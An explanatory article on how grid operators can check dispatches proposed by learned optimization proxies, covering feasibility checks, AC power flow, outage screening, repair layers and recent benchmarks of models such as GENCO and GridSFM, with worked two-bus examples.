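# Checking learned grid dispatch: quick feasibility tests and proofs of optimality

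## What is grid dispatch, and what does a learned model produce?

Grid dispatch is the decision of how much electricity each power plant on a network should produce over the next few minutes. A system operator, which runs a region's transmission grid, makes this decision continually. Supply must match demand at every moment, each power line has limited capacity, and some plants cost far more to run than others. Operators therefore use an optimization solver, a program that searches for the cheapest set of plant outputs within these limits. Researchers have recently also trained neural networks to propose a set of outputs in milliseconds, whereas a solver may need seconds or minutes.

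A dispatch proposed by a learned model usually comes with no guarantee, so its value to an operator depends on what the operator can check. Some checks need only additions and comparisons. Showing that the dispatch is close to the cheapest one, or that its prices are right, requires further evidence.

### From the day before to the next five minutes

In much of the United States, the operator is a non-profit regional organization that also runs the wholesale power market. These organizations manage the transmission needs of 190 million people, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's guide *RTO in America*. Plant owners submit offers stating how many megawatts a plant can supply and at what price, and software selects among the offers, as ISO New England's *Who decides where New England's electricity comes from?* (2026) explains.

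Scheduling for each day starts the day before because large plants take a long time to start up. In New England, offers close at 10:30 in the morning, the operator publishes the next day's schedule and prices by 13:30, and a reliability assessment at 17:00 can bring in more plants (Ma, 2024, *Unit Commitment and Dispatch*, a training course for market participants). The main decision is unit commitment, which means choosing which generators to switch on in each hour. Each generator has its own timing rules, such as how much notice it needs before starting and the minimum time it must then run. Few of these decisions change later. MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, settles 99% of them in the day-ahead market, according to *Learning Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Park and colleagues, 2021).

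Once the day begins, the operator takes the on/off schedule largely as given and chooses the output of running generators to meet demand at least cost within limits. This is called economic dispatch. New England's operator repeats it every five minutes, and the tariff text of PJM (2022), the operator for all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia, has the same interval. Each run uses metered output and demand, current offers, and binding transmission limits to produce a megawatt instruction for every plant and a price for every location.

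An example from FERC shows how a price is set when the network doesn't affect it. A 600 MW plant offers power at $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a 300 MW plant at $100 and a 150 MW plant at $150. To meet demand of 825 MW, the first plant supplies its full 600 MW and the second supplies 225 MW, while the third stays off. The second plant would also supply the next megawatt, so both running plants receive its price of $100 per MWh.

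On a real network, the price varies by place. The locational marginal price (LMP) is the cost of serving one more megawatt-hour at a given place, and FERC splits it into the cost of producing that energy, the energy lost on the way, and congestion on full lines. ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set* counts 900 pricing points in the region. In its example, a plant sells 100 MW a day ahead at $52 and another 50 MW in real time at $55, and collects $5,200 plus $2,750. PJM computes dispatch and prices in two successive runs, according to the passage of its market manual in PS-Wiki's *Energy Market*. Either the dispatch or the prices can be wrong on their own. A bad dispatch wastes fuel or strains equipment, while bad prices move money between companies even if every plant ran as it should have.

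### Economic dispatch as a linear program

A linear program minimizes a linear cost over variables that must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. For a grid, the variables are mainly the outputs of the generators, and the constraints refer to buses, the nodes where plants, customers and lines meet. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, write the problem in essentially this form:

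```
minimize    Σ c_g p_g + M Σ s_l            generation cost + penalties

subject to  Σ p_g = Σ d_b                  power balance
            Pmin_g ≤ p_g ≤ Pmax_g          generator limits
            f_l = Σ PTDF_lb (g_b − d_b)    line flows
            −F_l − s_l ≤ f_l ≤ F_l + s_l   line limits
            s_l ≥ 0                        overloads cannot be negative
```

Here p_g is the output of generator g, and c_g is its price per megawatt-hour. At bus b, d_b is the demand and g_b is the total output of the generators there. The power balance requires total output to equal total demand, and the generator limits keep each plant's output between its minimum and maximum. The flow equation uses a linear approximation of the physics to calculate the power f_l on each line l from the power injected at each bus. Its coefficients form the power transfer distribution factor (PTDF) matrix.

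The line limits keep each flow within the line's capacity F_l in either direction, but a flow may exceed that capacity by an overload s_l at a penalty of M per unit. A limit that a dispatch may exceed at a penalty in the objective is called a soft limit. Klamkin and colleagues set M to 150,000, which makes an overload a last resort. Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, notes that US operators also model thermal limits on lines as soft. MISO softens the power balance and the reserve requirements as well.

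Operators' models are bigger than this. Van Hentenryck's version includes reserves, the spare capacity that plants hold ready. Total reserve must reach a required level, and each plant's output plus its reserve must not exceed its maximum. MISO's version also limits how fast a plant can change its output and estimates line losses. All of this can still be written as a linear program.

Every constraint in such a program has a dual variable, or price, which at the optimum equals the cost saved by relaxing the constraint slightly. For a line limit, this is the hourly saving from one more megawatt of capacity on that line. Dual variables give a lower bound on the cost of every feasible dispatch, and operators derive locational prices from them.

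Three related problems differ mainly in how much physics and how many decisions they include. Optimal power flow (OPF) adds the network's physics to economic dispatch. DC OPF uses a linear approximation, which holds every voltage magnitude at its nominal value, assumes small voltage angles, and ignores losses and reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage but delivers no net energy). The program above is essentially a DC OPF, but it uses the PTDF matrix to eliminate the voltage angles that the usual textbook form keeps as variables. AC OPF keeps the full equations, which make the problem non-convex, so a solver can settle on a dispatch that is cheaper than all its neighbors but not the cheapest overall. Unit commitment adds a yes-or-no variable for each generator in each hour, along with start-up costs and timing rules. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck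 (2025) note in *PGLearn*, a collection of training data for learned OPF, that markets mostly use the DC form.

The yes-or-no variables create a large number of possible combinations. Ma counts 8 for three generators in one hour and about 1.55 × 10^231 for 32 generators over a day. The variables also change the character of the problem, because costs can jump when demand rises slightly. In Ma's three-plant exercise, the cheapest way to serve 100 MW costs $3,000 and uses a single plant whose maximum is 100 MW. At 101 MW, that plant can't meet demand alone, and it can't run with either of the other plants because their combined minimum output would exceed demand. The cheapest remaining option costs $4,030, so one extra megawatt adds $1,030.

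### What a solver returns

A solver returns other information along with the dispatch. JuMP's *Solutions*, a manual page for a widely used optimization modeling language, lists a status, the values of the variables (the "primal" solution), the values of the dual variables, the best known bound on the objective, and the gap between the objective and that bound. The status "optimal" means that the solver "found (and proved) a globally optimal solution". In the manual's worked example, the objective and the dual objective agree to within rounding error. When no feasible solution exists, the solver can return a certificate of infeasibility. A certificate is extra data that lets someone check a claim without trusting whoever produced it.

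For a linear dispatch problem, the operator gets everything on the list, but the other problems give less. An AC OPF solver typically returns a local solution, with a status that does not guarantee global optimality. *PGLearn* (Klamkin et al.) cites earlier experience, however, that the local solutions it uses are usually close to optimal.

For problems with yes-or-no variables, the solution file of the commercial solver Gurobi contains a status, an objective, a bound and a gap, but no information on the constraints, and hence no dual variables. In a small unit commitment problem from MIPLearn's *Getting started (JuMP)*, the solver keeps two of three generators on, at 60 MW and 40 MW, and reports a cost of $1,320 with a bound of $1,320. Because the bound equals the cost, no cheaper schedule exists, but the log contains no price for electricity. In New England's market, prices come from the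 economic dispatch that follows commitment.

### What a learned model returns

Dada and Lawrence (2025), in *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF*, sort learned approaches into direct and hybrid ones. A hybrid model helps a conventional solver, for instance by suggesting a good starting point or guessing which constraints the solver can drop. The solver still produces the final answer, along with its usual evidence. A direct model skips the solver and maps the grid data to a proposed solution. This is much faster but doesn't guarantee feasibility, meaning the solution may break some of the problem's constraints.

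A direct model of this kind is called an optimization proxy, a trained model that maps the data of a dispatch problem straight to a proposed solution. Van Hentenryck reserves "primal optimization proxy" for models whose output is always feasible. These are usually a neural network followed by a repair layer, a calculation that moves the network's output into the feasible set. *PGLearn* uses "optimization proxy" more broadly and warns that predicted solutions are often infeasible.

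In 2021, Chen and colleagues built a system that replicated MISO's market process on the French transmission grid, which has 6,708 buses and 1,890 generators. The model takes up to 24,403 numbers as input, including demands, offer prices, on/off decisions and the previous dispatch, and predicts each generator's output in megawatts. Because the on/off schedule and the forecasts are available by noon the day before, the operator can generate examples that afternoon, solve them conventionally, and have models ready by midnight, each covering one or a few hours of the coming day. Their predictions had relative errors below 0.6%.

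Chen and colleagues wanted to run many scenarios of demand and wind quickly and combine the results into measures of risk, not to replace the market's solver. A small error in any one scenario does little harm in this use. Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023) pursued the same application in *Real-Time Risk Analysis with Optimization Proxies*. The standard of evidence ought to depend on the use. Knowing the average error may be enough for a risk estimate over thousands of scenarios, but a plant's instruction or a company's bill depends on one particular answer.

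Most proxies return only a dispatch or, for AC problems, voltages from which the dispatch can be calculated. They give the operator no bound on cost, no dual variables and no status. Training data is probably part of the reason. Of two earlier public datasets that *PGLearn* reviews, one contained incomplete dual solutions and the other contained none. *PGLearn* itself supplies complete dual solutions across more than ten million samples. Dual proxies are an exception, since Van Hentenryck defines them as models that return valid lower bounds on cost.

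### A two-bus example

A grid with two buses and one line is enough to show what is missing. Bus A has a 200 MW plant that produces at $20/MWh and no demand. Bus B has a 200 MW plant at $50/MWh and all the demand, 150 MW. The line between them carries at most 100 MW. Since nobody consumes power at A, the flow on the line equals plant A's output, and the linear program shrinks to this:

```
minimize    20 p_A + 50 p_B
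subject to  p_A + p_B = 150     power balance
            0 ≤ p_A ≤ 200       limits of plant A
            0 ≤ p_B ≤ 200       limits of plant B
            −100 ≤ p_A ≤ 100    line limit
```

The line limit is hard in this version, but a soft limit would give the same optimum with any penalty above $30 per megawatt-hour of overload, because moving a megawatt-hour of production from B to A saves $30.

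With an unlimited line, plant A would serve everyone for $3,000 an hour. The actual line lets through 100 MW of the cheap power, and plant B has to make the other 50 MW. A proxy, given the same data, proposes something slightly different:

| | Plant A | Plant B | Flow on the line | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 100 MW | 50 MW | 100 MW | $4,500 |
| Proxy's proposal | 98 MW | 52 MW | 98 MW | $4,560 |

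The proposal makes 2 MW at B that A could have made for $30 less per megawatt-hour, so it costs $60 an hour too much, or 1.3%. A solver would also return prices, $20 at A and $50 at B. All this is easy to see with two buses but impossible to see on the French grid, and an operator who had to run the solver to find out would save no time by using the proxy. The useful case is therefore one where the operator knows the problem data and the proposal, 98 MW and 52 MW, but not the first row of the table.

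A person who wants the operator to act on that proposal, and to bill customers accordingly, is making three claims:

1. This dispatch is feasible.
2. It is nearly the cheapest.
3. The prices that go with it are right.

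## Which properties of a proposed dispatch can an operator check quickly?

Feasibility is the easiest of the three claims to test, because the operator doesn't have to search for a solution. The proposal already gives each plant's output, so the operator only has to put those values into the constraints and check that each constraint holds. How long this takes depends mostly on how much of the network's physics the constraints include.

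The table lists the usual checks and the number of operations each one needs on the 9,241-bus Pegase case, a large test grid based on the European transmission system. The counts are derived from the grid's size, which Klamkin and colleagues give as 1,445 generators, 4,895 loads and 16,049 branches (lines and transformers).

| Check | Data needed besides the proposal | Work on this grid | Work grows with |
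|---|---|---|---|
| Generator limits and ramps | Limits, ramp rates, previous outputs | About 6,000 comparisons | Generators |
| Power balance | Demands | About 6,000 additions | Generators + loads |
| Line flows (DC) | PTDF matrix, line limits | About 23 million multiplications | Generators × branches |
| AC balance, all voltages predicted | Demands, electrical data of each branch | About 80,000 terms to add up | Buses + branches |
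| AC power flow from set-points | The same | Several rounds, each with about 17,000 linear equations | Somewhat faster than buses |
| Flows after each single outage (DC) | Outage factors, emergency limits | About 258 million flow comparisons | Branches squared |

### Generator limits and power balance

For each generator, the operator compares the proposed output with the generator's minimum and maximum. A ramp limit adds two more comparisons, because it restricts how far the output can rise or fall from its previous value. A generator that runs at 200 MW and can change by 4 MW per minute may receive any instruction from 180 to 220 MW for the next five-minute interval. If the proposal also assigns reserves, the operator adds them to the output before comparing it with the maximum. When a comparison fails, the operator immediately knows which generator violates a limit and by how much.

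The operator checks the power balance by adding up all the outputs and subtracting all the demands. Computers round their arithmetic, so the result is rarely exactly zero and the operator has to choose a tolerance. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in accepting a system-wide imbalance of up to 1%. The paper's largest test grid has a nominal load of 13,218 MW, so at that load the tolerance would allow a mismatch of 132 MW, as much as a small power plant produces.

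### Line flows

Under the DC approximation, one matrix multiplication gives the flow on every branch. The operator subtracts demand from generation at each bus, multiplies the result by the PTDF matrix, and compares each flow with the branch's limit in both directions. Each entry of the matrix is the share of a megawatt that flows over a given branch when that megawatt enters the grid at a given bus and leaves at a fixed reference bus.

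Because the calculation is linear, the operator can compute the demand and generation parts separately. The demand part takes 16,049 × 4,895, or about 79 million, multiplications, but it doesn't depend on the proposal, so the operator can compute it in advance. The generation part takes 16,049 × 1,445, or about 23 million. An ordinary processor can do billions of multiplications per second, so the generation part should take a few hundredths of a second at most.

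Graphics processors are much faster when there are many proposals to check. Klamkin and colleagues ran their models on 240,000 demand scenarios for this grid in 0.64 seconds, which is less than 3 microseconds per scenario. That time includes computing each proposal's cost with overload penalties, which requires calculating the flow on every branch.

The work quadruples if the numbers of generators and branches both double, but some of it is avoidable. *Fast simultaneous feasibility testing and applications for electrical power grids*, a patent in the US Department of Energy's database, describes a test that tracks only the points where generators and loads connect, which are fewer than the buses. It also computes some matrices in advance and reuses them across tests.

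On the two-bus grid, the matrix has a single row. If B is the reference bus, the entries are 1 for A and 0 for B, so the flow equals plant A's output. Here are the results for the proxy's proposal and for a different dispatch of 120 MW and 30 MW:

| | 98 MW at A, 52 MW at B | 120 MW at A, 30 MW at B |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant between 0 and 200 MW | Pass | Pass |
| Total output of 150 MW | Pass | Pass |
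| Flow of at most 100 MW | 98 MW, pass | 120 MW, fails by 20 MW |
| Cost per hour | $4,560 | $3,900 |

The infeasible dispatch is $600 cheaper than the true optimum of $4,500 because it uses 20 MW more cheap power than the line can carry. An operator who compared proposals by cost alone would pick it, unless a penalty for exceeding a soft limit raised its cost enough. Cost is therefore of little use for comparing dispatches until the operator has checked that their flows are within the line limits.

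### AC balance when the model predicts every voltage

The exact AC equations describe the network by the voltage at each bus, which has a magnitude V and an angle θ. Once all the voltages are known, every flow follows from a formula. At each bus i, two equations must hold, which Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes*, write as follows:

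```
Pg_i − Pd_i = V_i Σ_j V_j (G_ij cos θ_ij + B_ij sin θ_ij)     active power
Qg_i − Qd_i = V_i Σ_j V_j (G_ij sin θ_ij − B_ij cos θ_ij)     reactive power
```

The left side is generation minus demand at the bus, and the right side is the power flowing from the bus into the network. θ_ij is the difference between the angles at buses i and j, and G_ij and B_ij come from the electrical properties of the connection between them. The difference between the two sides is called the residual, or mismatch.

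If a model predicts every voltage, the operator only has to evaluate these formulas. G_ij and B_ij are zero for buses with no direct connection, so each sum has only a few terms. The calculation therefore takes fewer operations than the PTDF multiplication, even though it models the physics more exactly.

Giraud and colleagues check a dispatch with matrix products. They multiply the voltages by a matrix of line properties to get the currents, combine voltages and currents to get the power entering the network at each bus, and add the demand there to get the generation the bus would need. If the bus has a plant, the operator takes this number as the plant's output and compares it with the plant's limits. If the bus has no plant, the number must be zero, and any other value is a violation. The same calculation gives the voltage magnitudes and line currents, which the operator can also compare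 with their limits.

Models that predict voltages directly often fail the power-balance test on large grids. Song and colleagues trained two such models on five grids of 2,312 to 5,658 buses, including the Korean system. Both models kept at least 99.99% of generators and buses within their output and voltage limits, so an operator who tested only those limits would find almost nothing wrong. But active power balanced to within 0.01 (1 MW, if the unit is the customary 100 MW) at only 6% to 52% of buses, depending on the model and the grid.

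The operator also needs to check each bus separately, because surpluses at some buses can cancel shortages at others in a system-wide total. On the 793-bus grid of Giraud and colleagues, a standard voltage-predicting model matched 99.2% of active demand when they summed over the whole system, but only 89.5% when they measured it bus by bus. They explain that small voltage errors can cause large mismatches because some branches have very low impedance, so a slight voltage difference across them drives a large current. In their example, a voltage error of 0.01 produces a current error of about 50, both in per unit (multiples of a reference value).

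### AC power flow from set-points alone

Other models predict only set-points, which are the active power and voltage magnitude that each plant should hold. Plant controls can follow set-points directly, but to find the flows, the operator first has to solve a power flow, which calculates the remaining voltages from the balance equations. This is much easier than solving an AC OPF because there is no cost to minimize.

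The voltage angle is unknown at every bus but one, and the voltage magnitude is also unknown at buses without a plant. The exception is the slack bus, which serves as the reference for the angles. Its plant also covers the line losses, because they aren't known in advance. For the Pegase grid, this gives roughly 17,000 unknowns and as many equations.

The standard way to solve them is the Newton-Raphson method:

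1. Guess the unknowns, for instance with every magnitude at its nominal value and every angle at zero.
2. Put the guess into the balance equations and calculate the residuals.
3. Stop if the largest residual is within the tolerance.
4. Calculate the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each equation for a small change in each unknown.
5. Solve a system of linear equations for the correction that would remove the residuals if the network were linear. Apply the correction and go back to step 2.

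Step 5 takes most of the time. Inverting the Jacobian takes a lot of computation for large grids, so Song and colleagues use LU factorization to split the Jacobian into two triangular matrices that are easy to solve with.

The two-bus proposal needs only two corrections. Both buses have plants, so the only unknown is the angle θ between their voltages. If both voltages are at their nominal values and the line has no losses and a reactance of 0.1 per unit on a 100 MW base, the flow in megawatts is 1,000 × sin θ, which has to equal 98. At θ = 0 the residual is 98 MW and the slope is 1,000 MW per radian, so the first correction gives θ = 0.098. The flow is then 97.84 MW, which leaves a residual of 0.16 MW, and the second correction reduces that to about one watt.

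Once the method has converged, the operator tests the quantities that the proposal left open:

- the voltage magnitude at every bus without a plant
- the reactive power of every plant
- the active power of the plant at the slack bus
- the thermal limit of every branch, which applies to active and reactive power combined: p² + q² ≤ s², where s is the branch's rating

In the example, each end of the line draws 4.8 megavars of reactive power. The combined loading is √(98² + 4.8²) = 98.1 MVA (megavolt-amperes, the unit for active and reactive power together), so the proposal passes if the line is rated at 100 MVA. The DC optimum of 100 MW would load the line to 100.1 MVA and fail.

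These tests catch bad proposals. Song and colleagues also trained three models, including one of their own design, that use a power flow to complete their predictions. All three balanced power at 99.9% or more of buses. On the 5,658-bus grid, however, their own model kept 96% of generators within reactive-power limits, while the other two kept only 76% and 53%. Solving the power flow removes the power-balance residuals, so any error in the set-points shows up as a violated limit instead.

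Solving the power flow takes a modest but no longer negligible amount of time. The model by Song and colleagues took 68 milliseconds on the 2,312-bus grid and 250 milliseconds on the 5,658-bus grid for prediction and power flow together, so the power flow can use up much of the time that prediction saves. Occasionally the power-flow method doesn't converge. A different starting guess might work, so this doesn't prove that the set-points are impossible, but without a solution the operator has nothing to test and would have to reject the proposal.

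### Flows after an outage

If a dispatch passes all these checks, the grid works as long as nothing breaks. *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems* (Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed, 2019) explains that reliability rules in North America also require that no line exceed its limit after the loss of any single line. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion.

Under the DC approximation, the operator can calculate flows after an outage from the flows before it. *An Accelerated-Decomposition Approach for Security-Constrained Unit Commitment with Corrective Network Reconfiguration* (2019) uses this formula for the flow on line k after the loss of line c:

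```
flow on k after the outage = flow on k + LODF_kc × flow on c
```

The line outage distribution factor, LODF_kc, is the share of line c's flow that shifts onto line k when line c is lost. It depends on the network, not the dispatch, so the operator can compute the factors in advance. Each test then takes one multiplication, one addition and a comparison with the emergency limit, which is the loading a line can withstand for a short time.

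Suppose the line between A and B were two identical lines of 50 MW each. The proposal of 98 MW and 52 MW puts 49 MW on each line, which is within the limit. If one line fails, its whole flow moves to the other, which then carries 49 + 1 × 49 = 98 MW. With an emergency limit of 60 MW, that is 38 MW too much, so the proposal fails the outage check. Plant A could safely send only 60 MW, and the cheapest dispatch would cost $5,700 an hour instead of $4,500.

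Failing this test doesn't always rule out the dispatch, because Plant B might be able to raise its output quickly enough after the outage to relieve the remaining line. *An Accelerated-Decomposition Approach* therefore uses the formula as a screen. Only the outages that fail it need a slower second step, which solves a small optimization problem to see whether an emergency change in generation would restore feasibility.

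The Pegase grid has 16,049 possible outages, each leaving 16,048 branches to check. That makes about 258 million flows per dispatch, and about 6 billion for a 24-hour schedule. The table of factors alone would fill about 2 gigabytes. But each test is so simple that a single processor should check one dispatch in around a second, and because the tests are independent, they can run on many processors at once.

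Most of the pairs of lines also have little effect on each other. According to *Corrective Control to Handle Forecast Uncertainty* (2016), most factors are smaller than 0.001, and skipping those below a threshold greatly reduces the work with acceptable accuracy. If a line carrying 1,000 MW is lost, skipping a factor below 0.001 causes an error of less than 1 MW in the other line's flow.

The exact AC version has no such shortcut, because each outage changes the network and requires its own power flow. At a tenth of a second each, all 16,049 outages would take 27 minutes on one processor. Operators can reduce this time by checking only a selected list of outages.

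### The same check inside the solver

Conventional solvers also rely on these quick checks, because writing every line limit into the optimization problem makes it large and slow to solve. Xavier and colleagues note that a large system can easily have hundreds of millions of base-case and post-outage limits, and that enforcing a very small subset is usually enough to satisfy all the others.

The lazy-constraint method finds that subset by trial. Klamkin and colleagues use it for their conventional solver, in these steps:

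1. Solve the dispatch problem with no line limits at all.
2. Calculate the flow on every branch with the PTDF matrix.
3. Add the limit of each overloaded branch to the problem and solve again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is no new overload.

On the two-bus grid, the first solve has plant A serve all the demand for $3,000. This sends 150 MW over the line, 50 MW above its limit, so the solver adds that limit as a constraint. In the second solve, plant A produces 100 MW and the other plant produces 50 MW, and no overload remains.

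The result is optimal for the full problem, although the solver left out most of the limits. A problem with fewer limits is a relaxation, an easier problem whose feasible set contains the original's, so its cheapest dispatch can't cost more than the original's. If that dispatch also meets every omitted limit, no feasible dispatch in the full problem is cheaper. The feasibility check proves optimality here only because a solver had already optimized the relaxed problem. A proxy's dispatch can pass the same check without being optimal, as the proposal of 98 MW and 52 MW does.

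The lazy method's speedup is greater on larger grids. Compared with a version that includes all line limits and keeps the voltage angles as variables, it was about 15 times faster on a 1,354-bus grid, 45 times faster on a 2,869-bus grid and 250 times faster on the Pegase grid.

A learned model can help choose the starting subset. Xavier and colleagues trained one to predict which transmission limits a unit commitment problem will need, and others to suggest starting schedules and narrow the search. On grids of up to 6,515 buses, their methods made the solver 4.3 times faster on average while keeping its guarantee of optimality. If the solver then tests every limit, one that the model wrongly left out requires another round of solving but doesn't make the answer wrong.

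### The simultaneous feasibility test in market software

Market operators run this kind of loop every day. PJM's *Manual 11* (2025) describes three programs that run in sequence in its day-ahead market. Resource Scheduling & Commitment solves the unit commitment problem. Scheduling, Pricing & Dispatch then solves the economic dispatch for each hour and calculates the locational prices. Finally, the Simultaneous Feasibility Test checks whether the grid could physically carry the result.

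The test runs an AC analysis of each contingency, or possible outage, on a list. For each violation, it passes a new constraint back to the dispatch program, which has to find a schedule that satisfies it. According to an earlier revision of the manual, quoted in PS-Wiki's *Resource Scheduling & Commitment* (2025), the software at that time built a power-flow model for each hour of the next day from the planned network layout, the scheduled generation and demand, and the planned exchanges with neighboring grids.

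*Fast evaluation of security constraints in a security constrained unit commitment algorithm* (Holzer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar loop that MISO used in 2019. Its solver first chose the on/off schedule with only a small watchlist of security constraints. MISO then fixed that schedule, evaluated all the remaining constraints, added any that were violated, and re-optimized only the dispatch. This saves time but weakens the guarantee, because a constraint added after the schedule is fixed can't change which plants run, and a different schedule might have been cheaper.

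Faster tests can run during unit commitment. *Fast Simultaneous Feasibility Test with Electrical Power Grid Perturbations over States*, by Pan, Holzer and Veeramany, describes one that fits on a single workstation. Running it inside the unit commitment solver shortens the total solution time.

An operator could use the same software to check a dispatch for violations whether it came from a solver or a neural network. But a neural network proxy has no step for adding a new constraint and optimizing again, so the operator would have to repair a rejected proposal or pass the problem to a fallback solver, a conventional solver kept ready for such cases.

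## What does a passed feasibility check leave open?

Rejected proposals waste time, so researchers have built repairs into the models to make every proposal pass at least some of the checks. These repairs differ in which constraints they cover. Even a dispatch that passes every check can be unsafe if a check used wrong data or too loose a tolerance.

### Models that pass by construction

The simplest repair is clipping, which replaces any output outside its limits with the nearest limit:

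```
clipped value = max(min(value, upper limit), lower limit)
```

Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, tested clipping on a learned AC OPF model for a 118-bus grid. Clipping removed every limit violation they measured, and the cost gap to the solver's solution rose only from 0.052% to 0.069%. But the average power-balance residual was still 0.040 per unit, or 4 MW on the customary 100 MW base, because clipping adjusts each number separately and the power balance depends on many of them together.

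The proportional response layer repairs the balance as well. The network first predicts an output within limits for every generator. If the total is too low, the layer raises every generator by the same fraction η of its spare capacity. If the total is too high, it lowers every generator by the same fraction of its distance to its minimum. With P for the total predicted output and D for total demand, the version that Klamkin and colleagues use is equivalent to this:

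```
P < D:   new p_g = p_g + η (Pmax_g − p_g)     η = (D − P) / (Σ Pmax − P)
P ≥ D:   new p_g = p_g − η (p_g − Pmin_g)     η = (P − D) / (P − Σ Pmin)
```

Suppose a network proposes 92 MW at A and 8 MW at B for the two-bus grid. That is 50 MW short of the 150 MW demand, and the two plants together have 300 MW of spare capacity, so η is 1/6. Plant A goes up by a sixth of its 108 MW of spare capacity, or 18 MW, and plant B by a sixth of its 192 MW, or 32 MW. The repaired dispatch is 110 MW at A and 40 MW at B, which meets demand exactly.

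The layer works whenever demand lies between the generators' total minimum and total maximum, because η then lies between 0 and 1. It takes only a few operations per generator, and researchers can train the network on the cost of the repaired dispatch, so the network learns to account for the repair. But the formula doesn't include line flows. In the example, the repair increased the flow from A to B from 92 MW to 110 MW, which is over the line's 100 MW limit.

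A projection layer can take the line limits into account by finding the feasible point closest to the network's prediction. In the example, that point is 100 MW and 50 MW. It is also the cheapest dispatch, but only by luck, since a projection minimizes distance, not cost. Klamkin and colleagues point to two existing designs, RAYEN and Πnet, that can impose any convex constraints on a network's output. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) note in *GENCO* that this takes more computation and a more complicated model.

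AC constraints aren't convex, and their feasible set can consist of separate pieces. A small change in demand can then move the best dispatch from one piece to another. A neural network is a continuous function, so it can't make that jump and will output infeasible points in between. In *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that projection still has a unique answer on the right piece if the prediction is close enough to a local optimum. How close depends on properties of that optimum, which an operator doesn't know beforehand. But in their experiments, the projection converged for every model they fine-tuned to a particular grid.

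Before projecting, Bhan and colleagues solve a power flow to complete the neural network's prediction. The neural network predicts only set-points, which the model clips to their limits. Newton's method then runs for at most 40 steps, stopping once no residual exceeds 0.00001 per unit (1 kW on a 100 MW base). Line flows and the voltages that aren't set-points may still violate their limits.

A solver can also use completion for only some of the variables. GENCO, a neural solver from IBM Research and its partners, predicts all voltages and the active output of every generator, and keeps voltage magnitudes and active outputs within limits by passing them through an S-shaped function. It then calculates each plant's reactive power from the balance equation at its bus, which makes the reactive balance exact there but means the plant can exceed its reactive limit. HH-MPNN, a rival model, bounds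 the reactive output instead, so it never breaks those limits but balances reactive power less well. On the 118-bus grid, HH-MPNN's average reactive residual was 0.199 Mvar, compared with 0.005 Mvar for GENCO.

### Where feasibility stood in 2026

Google DeepMind's announcement *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a coding agent, which uses the Gemini language model to design algorithms, improved a graph neural network for AC OPF. The network's success at finding feasible solutions rose from 14% to over 88%, which greatly reduced the need for post-processing. The announcement doesn't define "feasible", name the grid or give a tolerance, so the figure is hard to compare with anyone else's. At 88%, roughly one proposal in eight would need a repair or the fallback solver.

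Puech and colleagues tested GENCO on six grids of 14 to 2,000 buses, with 15,000 cases for each grid. They report the size of each kind of violation, averaged over all buses or lines and all test cases. The average cost gap was at most 0.3%, and average violations were below 0.35% of the corresponding average limit or power injection. GENCO comes very close to feasibility by this measure, but they don't count feasible solutions, so the results don't show what share of the dispatches an operator could accept.

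The white paper released in May with Microsoft's GridSFM, a single model for many different grids, uses "feasible" in another sense. The paper, *GridSFM* (Yang, Britto and colleagues, 2026), describes a classifier that labels a scenario feasible if it has some valid AC OPF solution, even if the dispatch GridSFM proposes isn't one. The classifier correctly labeled 96.0% of the feasible scenarios and 96.3% of the infeasible ones that came from actual solver runs.

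Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, tested the proposed dispatches themselves. They ran the open version of GridSFM on 500 scenarios for each of two synthetic grids, one with 2,000 buses on the footprint of Texas and one with 500 buses on that of South Carolina. They calculated the mismatch at every bus and counted a line as overloaded if its loading exceeded 100.1% of its rating. They also fine-tuned the model on up to 1,000 solved examples per grid:

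| Grid | Examples for fine-tuning | Median cost gap | Largest active-power mismatch at any bus (median case) | Cases with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0 | 5.36% | 648 MW | 100% |
| Texas | 100 | 0.44% | 89 MW | 24.1% |
| Texas | 1,000 | 1.36% | 56 MW | 17.9% |
| South Carolina | 0 | 46.0% | 325 MW | 100% |
| South Carolina | 100 | 8.56% | 59 MW | 100% |
| South Carolina | 1,000 | 1.08% | 56 MW | 100% |

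The version with the smallest cost gap in the table, 0.44%, still left a bus 89 MW out of balance in the median case. None of the predictions violated a voltage, angle or generator limit. Song and colleagues' voltage-predicting models also satisfied nearly all the simple limits but got the power balance wrong.

These are raw predictions, without the power flow and projection that Bhan and colleagues added in September. With projection, they report feasible dispatches on 10,000-bus systems at a cost gap of 0.57%. The two papers are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that the repair accounts for much of the feasibility. Kemabonta and colleagues also used the predictions as starting points for a conventional solver. Predictions from a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples made the solver 1.55 times faster on the South Carolina grid, while a plain DC OPF solution made it 1.48 times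 faster.

IBM Research and its partners suggest using GENCO for most scenarios, checking its answers for residuals and violations, and sending suspect cases to a classical AC solver, according to Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality*. Microsoft's model card, *Grid Small Foundation Model (GridSFM)* (2026), restricts GridSFM to research and rules out using it for real-time operational decisions.

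### Overloads that appear as a cost

Proxies for economic dispatch often guarantee feasibility, as the proportional response layer does, but the guarantee covers only the problem as formulated. Klamkin and colleagues treat line limits as soft, so the repaired dispatch of 110 MW and 40 MW counts as feasible even though it overloads a line by 10 MW. The objective includes a penalty for the overload.

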